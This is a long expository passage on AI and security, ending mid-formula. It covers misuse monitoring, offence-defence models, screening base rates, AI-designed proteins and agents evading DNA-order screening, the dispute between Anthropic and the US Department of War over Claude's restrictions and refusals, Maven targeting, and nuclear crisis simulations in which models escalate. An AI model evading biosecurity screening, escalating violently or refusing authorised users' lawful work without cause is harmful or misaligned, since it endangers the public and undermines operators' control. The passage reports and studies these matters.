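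A month of prompts from a bank or law firm would be valuable to a thief. It may also contain privileged legal advice or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September after customers objected. The new system will let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will scan the records and send any warning to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention.

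OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system meant to detect misuse across many requests despite zero retention. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

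Warning the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen their password, but less so when the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic reduces that risk by choosing who is eligible and checking all traffic in real time, but it gives up some of its ability to investigate. No developer can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs on private hardware.

### Does AI favour the defender?

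The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. Rebecca Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that this balance depends on what it costs to build and run a capable organisation, so it differs from one pair of opponents to the next. Her argument disputes the view that attackers have the advantage online, which people often assume because an attacker needs only one way in while the defender has to guard everything. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. She estimates that it cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders.

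Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. As a simple model of this, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers are left with 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws on average. That is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 again when p is 0.9. Once p passes 0.5, more searching by both sides makes the program safer.

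This good outcome depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix only a share r, attackers keep 100 × p × (1 − r × p) usable flaws. Maintainers had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported by November. With r at that level and p at 0.9, attackers keep about 80. Whenever r is below one half, more searching on both sides leaves attackers with more usable flaws. The 12 per cent will rise as maintainers work through the queue, and many of the flaws are minor. But the model suggests that funding maintainers may now improve security more than another scan would.

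Defenders with early access to a model have only a few months to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before open-weight models catch up. Mozilla can do this because it owns its code, employs engineers and can send updates straight to its users, but a volunteer project with a long backlog probably can't. Anthropic hopes that developers will eventually be able to catch most flaws before they release a program. But AI also lets people with little expertise write software, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that poor code written this way is already entering companies and shared repositories.

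Organisations that can't adopt AI defences at all are in the worst position. Murphy and Stone (2025), as summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, call these underfunded bodies with old systems "trailing-edge" organisations. Their attackers have better tools while their own defences barely change, so AI can make them less safe even if it makes the average organisation safer.

Access to the best models is also uneven. Anthropic chose the first 50 or so Glasswing partners and later added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. Access can also be withdrawn, as it was for defenders abroad in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country whose attackers have frontier models, but whose defenders do not, is in the same position as a trailing-edge organisation.

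## Searching for rare threats among people and pathogens

A network security team looks for a few intrusions among billions of events. Similarly, border agencies search passenger lists for smugglers and terrorists, banks search payments for laundered money, and health agencies search sewage for new diseases. Threats are so rare in these searches that even a very accurate system can flag mostly harmless cases for investigation.

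### From records to suspects

A monitoring system collects records, such as bookings, payments or phone calls, and links those that seem to belong to the same person. This step introduces mistakes because two people can share a name and one person can spell a name in several ways. The system then scores each person. A simple system adds points for each warning sign on a list, such as a one-way ticket bought with cash. A machine-learning system compares past confirmed cases with ordinary ones and calculates which combinations of features separate them. That works well for card fraud, where banks confirm new cases every day, but badly for terrorism, where there are few past cases and the next attacker may not resemble the last. The operators choose a threshold, and investigators review everyone who scores above it.

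Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of real threats among all the cases examined. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate b:

share of flagged cases that are real = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a country screens 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. Its system catches 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. A second, independent check then keeps 95 per cent of the threats caught and removes 99 per cent of the false alarms.

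| | Real threats | Harmless people | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone examined | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged at the first check | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| Left after the second check | about 940 | about 1,000 | about 48% |

The first check is 99.9 per cent accurate, but 99 of every 100 people it flags are harmless. If each case took an investigator one day, the flagged cases would occupy about 460 investigators for a year. The operators could raise the threshold for flagging someone. If that cut sensitivity to 80 per cent and the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent, investigators would get about 10,800 cases, of which 7 per cent would be real threats. But the system would miss 200 threats instead of ten.

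The second check works much better in this example, but only because it makes its mistakes about different people. If the first system flags an aid worker who sends money to Syria every month and often flies to Turkey, a second algorithm that reads the same payments and flights will probably flag him too, because those records do make him look like someone who finances terrorism. If the second check removed only half of the false alarms, fewer than 2 per cent of the remaining cases would be real. Calling the aid worker's employer would be a more independent check because it would add information the first system never had.

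### What audits of real systems have found

The US Transportation Security Administration once ran a programme in which airport officers gave passengers points for signs of stress or deception and pulled aside those above a threshold. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the programme in *Aviation Security* (2010). Over about four years, about two billion passengers boarded at the participating airports. Officers sent about 152,000 of them for extra screening, and police arrested about 1,100, many over immigration status or outstanding warrants. The GAO also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through these airports, on at least 23 occasions, but it couldn't tell whether officers had observed any of these people. Terrorists would be just as rare among passengers if an algorithm did the scoring.

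European police compare airline passenger records with watchlists and with patterns of suspicious travel. In Germany, automated matching produced about 94,000 hits in its first seven months, and officers confirmed 277 of them by hand, according to government figures from 2019. In a 2022 ruling on the scheme, the EU's Court of Justice noted that at least five of every six people the automated search flagged across the EU in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The court allowed the searches to continue but required human review and barred self-learning systems that could change their own criteria.

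Banks have the most experience with this kind of search. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, so most alerts did not lead to a report. At the median bank, 4 per cent of reports led to some follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may be too low, because the banks want lighter rules and investigators can use a report without telling the bank.

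London's Metropolitan Police had far better results with live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, their cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, and officers made 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly identified were Black. The police don't know how many wanted people the cameras missed. Finding wanted people is much easier than predicting which stranger will commit a crime, because the police already know whom they are looking for and an officer can check a match on the spot.

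Sensitivity is hard to measure in any of these systems because no one has a complete list of the threats. Reviewers can instead ask whether a programme ever changed an outcome. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, asked this in 2014 about the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

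A search can be worthwhile even if few of the cases it flags are real. A false alarm that delays someone for two minutes at a baggage desk may be acceptable, but one that freezes a bank account or leads to an arrest is much harder to justify.

### Detecting outbreaks

Many viruses pass from infected people into the sewer, often before those people feel ill enough to see a doctor. Health agencies can test a sample from a treatment plant for a known virus, or they can sequence it, which means reading the order of the chemical letters in its genetic material. Software then compares millions of short fragments of that sequence with databases of known organisms. To find something new, it can look for fragments that resemble those of a dangerous virus family, or for any sequence whose share of the sample grows each week.

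Sequencing sewage for a specific virus has given useful warning. *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission* (Karthikeyan et al., 2022) reports that sewage sequencing in San Diego detected new coronavirus variants up to 14 days before sequencing of patient samples did. In the same year, British officials found related polioviruses in London sewage over several months, and offered booster vaccines to children aged one to nine before doctors had reported any cases of paralysis.

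Looking for an unknown virus is harder because nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from other sources. If one fragment in ten million belongs to the new virus when 1 per cent of a city is infected, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments would expect to find about 100 from the virus. It would expect to find only one when 0.01 per cent of the city is infected. Reading more fragments gives an earlier warning but costs more. A sewage sample also can't show who is ill, which limits what doctors can do with it but makes it far less intrusive than searching people's records.

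Hospitals can sequence samples from patients whose illness ordinary tests can't explain. Benoit and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven years of results from one such test, covering 4,828 samples, mostly of spinal fluid, from patients with suspected infections of the brain and nervous system. The test had a sensitivity of 63 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent. If one in five of those tested has an infection, about 98 per cent of positives would be real, by the formula above. If a health service used the same test on the general public to look for an infection that affects one person in 100,000, fewer than two positives in a thousand would be real.

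### Screening DNA orders

Companies that synthesise made-to-order DNA for laboratories can screen each order before shipping by comparing it with databases of "sequences of concern". According to *BioFirewall* (2026), this practice entered US policy through a 2024 White House framework. If an order matches, staff can ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. This second check matters a great deal because scientists with good reasons to study dangerous pathogens will also trigger matches. It is also fairly independent of the first, because the DNA sequence doesn't contain the customer's identity or institution.

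Screening by similarity can miss proteins designed with AI. What a protein does depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can propose proteins with a similar shape but a quite different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They produced more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern on computers and ran them through four screening tools, which didn't reliably detect them. Before publishing, they told the tools' developers and helped to improve the software. The updated tools caught on average 97 per cent of the variants predicted to be most likely to still work. The team never made the proteins to test those predictions.

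The improvement may not last. On a 2026 benchmark described in *BioFirewall*, AI agents did better than the median human expert on tasks that included getting past DNA-order screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends screening for what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles, and warns that companies' practices vary widely. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench leave another gap, because their owners don't have to order DNA from anyone. Screening therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. A would-be attacker also still needs the laboratory skill that earlier studies of biological misuse tried to measure.

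### What AI adds to domestic surveillance

Governments hold tax, travel, immigration and police records. They can also buy data collected by phone apps, advertisers and data brokers, including people's locations. In a 2022 report, later declassified, advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence found that such data had clear intelligence value. They also warned that it could reveal sensitive facts about almost anyone, and that intelligence agencies didn't fully know what they were buying.

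Labour used to limit how many people's records an agency could review. An analyst who needs an hour for each person can get through perhaps 1,800 people a year, so reviewing 100 million people would take more than 55,000 analysts. A language model can read the messages, link them to the location records and write a summary of each person for a small fraction of the cost. But it doesn't change the base rate of threats, and it can convincingly describe a harmless person as suspicious.

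American law limits the collection of data more than its analysis. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it didn't read the ruling as requiring a warrant for location data it bought. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate didn't pass it. Other rules restrict the military's role in law enforcement and limit what intelligence agencies can collect on Americans, but they are looser for publicly available information. Supporters of these purchases point out that a foreign government or an advertiser can buy the same data, and argue that it would be odd to forbid it only to the agencies that protect the country. An obvious reply is that the government, unlike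 an advertiser, can arrest people.

Evidence from China shows that the effect of a flag depends heavily on what the authorities do next. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The app was linked to a platform that combined many kinds of personal data, and it directed officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. According to leaked police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. They therefore detained about two thirds of the people flagged, whereas European officers dismissed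 most of their hits after checking them. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated and said the camps were vocational training centres.

This evidence is several years old, and no Chinese audit shows how many of those people were real threats. More recent evidence is indirect. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had built the system. American practice is better documented, largely because courts, auditors and legislators can force agencies to disclose some of it.

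### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, fought publicly over issues including what AI should do with data on Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

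Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake might be so grave. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

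The Department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) argued that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Under Secretary Emil Michael later recalled Anthropic's leaders suggesting that the Department could phone for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may refuse government business, but a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

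The Department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who should set the limits than about a planned programme. Requiring surveillance to be lawful is a weak limit if the law permits the purchase of bulk data. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can already gather records ranging from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. But a private company isn't an obvious choice to fill gaps in the law, since voters can't remove its executives.

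On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), formal letters in early March made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk.

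The Department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence of that. Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model once it is on the Department's systems. The Department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had kept negotiating after calling the company a threat. Lin stressed that the Department could choose any supplier but couldn't impose such broad penalties. A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, although the administration was not fully united on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick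 comments*).

The second case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed what it called a contained financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The second statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users more than once, and that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform. The majority held that the Department had excluded the company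 for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

The two courts were partly addressing different dangers. Lin was right that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but a model can still refuse a task because of its training. But other companies' models pose this danger too, and the Department can test for it before deployment. The one refusal that Lin described in detail arose because a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Department that he did not object to the operation abroad.

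On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably agree. By then the Department had already removed Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August but took until about October because the model was built into so many systems, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The technology chief of Palantir, whose military data platform had used Claude, said the change had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). A win on rehearing could lift the exclusion, but it wouldn't oblige the Department to buy Claude again or settle how far the military may use AI to search data on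 Americans.

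## Military intelligence and warning of attack

Armed forces collect far more pictures and signals than people can examine. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The US military relies heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System to handle this volume. Maven used Claude until the Department of War removed the model in 2026. The system grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017, which Google left the following year after its employees protested.

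### From sensor to strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps from collecting data to striking a target. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals supply the data, and in 2024 the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in the pictures, and an analyst checks the labels. An algorithm then ranks the forces that could hit the target, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. This work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved the information between them by hand. Maven now also uses language models to answer questions in plain English and search for patterns across thousands of detections.

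Targeting has become much faster and can take far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. A senior official said in September that it had struck 13,000 in 38 days; by then Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO's own version reached full technical capability in June (NATO, 2026).

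These figures measure output, not how many of the targets Maven identified correctly. Public evidence on accuracy is thin and old. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven's image recognition. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figure. Unless the models have improved a great deal, correct identification depends heavily on the analyst who checks the yellow box.

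### Warning, and the fear of a first strike

Similar tools can look for signs of a coming attack. NGA's ASPEN programme learns what normal activity looks like at known sites, so analysts can spot a change before a launch. Preparations for a large invasion are hard to hide because troops, fuel and field hospitals have to move. Satellites showed Russia's build-up around Ukraine for months before February 2022, and the United States published some of what it knew. That gave Ukraine's allies time to prepare, although it didn't stop the invasion. Good warning can also make a crisis safer, since a government that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to act on a rumour. But real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false.

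Better tracking is more dangerous when it finds nuclear weapons, because nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect their missiles by hardening them, for instance in reinforced silos, or by concealing them on trucks and submarines. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and better sensors have undercut concealment. They advised the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and to avoid reducing its own arsenal.

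A state that fears losing its missiles to an attack might build more of them, scatter them in a crisis, let local commanders fire them, or launch on warning before the attack lands. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the worry that smaller nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively". The state with the better sensors may not plan to attack, but its rival can't be sure of that.

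However, an attacker has to find nearly every missile. If a state has 50 mobile missiles and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, and 2.5 missiles survive on average. At 99 per cent each, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 61 per cent. In practice the chances are linked, because a sensor that can see through one kind of camouflage exposes every missile that uses it, and a good new decoy protects many missiles at once.

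Critics of Lieber and Press emphasize this difficulty. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that the ocean is vast and noisy, and that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. On land, the defender can use tunnels and decoys, move at night, or attack the satellites. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for their claim as it applies to American missile submarines. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, sets out another reply, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because few leaders would accept a small chance of losing a city.

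Those who take the danger seriously reply, as an article in War on the Rocks does, that other military capabilities can make up for AI's limits in finding hidden weapons. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that a country far ahead in AI could then build the means for a disarming strike faster than its rival could build countermeasures.

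Critics who doubt that AI can expose retaliatory forces have the better case on submarines, at least for now. Their case is weaker for a small country with a few dozen mobile launchers and few roads. Fear of being tracked may matter before the technology works, because states keep their best sensors secret and rivals have to guess what those sensors can detect. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) suggests managing the vulnerability by strengthening deterrence, investing in defences, or negotiating to keep retaliatory forces viable.

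### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

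Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* warns that militaries may be dismantling the "human margin" that prevented a catastrophe that year. In Petrov's case, that margin included a second source of evidence and enough time to consider it. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment can save time, but an officer who sees only the result may not know that the sources disagree.

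### How people treat machine advice

Petrov overruled his machine correctly, but people often get this wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. Both have killed people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three allied airmen, partly because an automated aid misidentified aircraft and crews by habit left the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected that output, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

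The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice that was right or wrong at random and could then change their answer. The advice came from a supposed AI or a supposed human analyst, and the researchers described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

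People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Moderate knowledge of AI may therefore make people too trusting. But half the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and these rates measure reliance better than error. The participants were also civilians looking at drawings, and no lives were at stake.

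Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the original sample. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent. Training may explain the difference, although the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

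The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials with an AI adviser. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

No comparable public experiment has tested experienced officers using Maven in combat. In early 2026 the U.S. Army was still preparing instructors to teach Maven, and the official in charge said units were getting the system so fast that they needed training as soon as possible.

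### Crisis simulations with language models

Staff officers can now ask language models for advice, so researchers have tested what the models might recommend. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence. Those models are long out of date. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended the method to questions such as whether a model's choices carry legal and moral risks.

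In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

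Twenty-one games are too few to measure such rates precisely. Each deadline was also tied to a particular scenario, so the scenario may explain part of the effect. Every game had a winner, which gave the models a reason not to back down, and no humans played through the same situations for comparison.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested more models in a simpler way. They put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in under 2 per cent. Threats and use together averaged 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the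 countries' real policies. The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of crisis questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from how each study counts. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games that long, still far below his figures. The rest of the difference probably comes from the competition itself, the scenarios or the choice of models. Simulation design evidently affects the result so much that neither rate can serve as a forecast.

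Neither study shows what a government would do with a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and their models couldn't ask for more information or consult an ally. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions that models' behaviour reflects their training data and instructions, and that such experiments can't replace history or research on people. The instability is the most useful finding for a military buyer, because a model that gives different answers about nuclear threats when asked twice is a poor adviser, whichever answer is right.

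### What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Promises about other weapons are looser. A 2023 declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to avoid automation bias. A US directive from the same year calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

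Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent didn't define "major" or "involved", and a commander could be involved by approving a list of 500 targets or by studying each one for an hour.

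The strikes on Iran involved a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers shared the work and may have prepared some targets long before, so each decision could have taken much longer, but the public figures don't show how long. People may also exercise control by choosing a setting in advance. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected combatants, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

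A promise about nuclear launch doesn't cover most of what happens before a launch. The American nuclear warning and command system has more than 200 separate parts by some estimates, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025). A president could keep sole authority to launch while software interprets the satellite data, estimates how many minutes remain and drafts the options. A more exact promise would specify what evidence the decision-maker sees besides the software's conclusion, how long they have to consider it, and what the system does if nobody responds in time.

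## How states come to race, and what racing does to safety

A government that doubts its rival's promises has a reason to arm even if neither side wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of why. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders saw it as a threat and often overlooked how threatening their own ships looked to Germany.

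The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If attacking is easier, even a state that only wants to be left alone has to respond strongly to every increase in the other side's arms, and in a crisis it gains by striking first. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but European leaders believed that attacking was easier, which put both sides under pressure to move first. If offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a state can't tell a frightened neighbour from an aggressive one, because both buy the same things. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

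| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still feel safe |
| Offence and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

AI mostly belongs in the top row. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in its rival's, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are running drug research or planning air strikes. Choosing a column is harder, because the offence–defence balance differs from one pair of opponents to the next. A few measures are almost purely defensive. A state that repairs its own software, like one that builds forts or warning systems, threatens nobody directly. But Jervis points out that criminals can use bulletproof vests too. Similarly, a state with secure networks can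 attack others with less fear of retaliation.

The dilemma also depends on what a state would lose by trusting its rival and being wrong. A state that could survive the mistake can wait for clear evidence. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. People who disagree about racing for AI likewise often disagree about whether a rival could do lasting damage during six months with the better model.

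### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a small mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

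A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only with a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − D to the rival, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

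s − D ≤ s × (1 − e)

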